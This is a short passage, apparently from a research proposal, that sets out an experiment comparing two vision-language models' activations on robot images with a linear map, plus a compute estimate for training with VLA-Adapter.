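For the last two rows, researchers would fit a linear map between two VLMs' activations on the same robot images and divide the directions into those the map predicts well and those it doesn't. Both sets should account for the same share of the variance, because otherwise the set with more variance would restrict training more. The experiment takes little compute with a model as small as VLA-Adapter. A full training run of 10,000 steps takes less than five hours on four GPUs at the speed Dalal and colleagues report for Anchor-Align.
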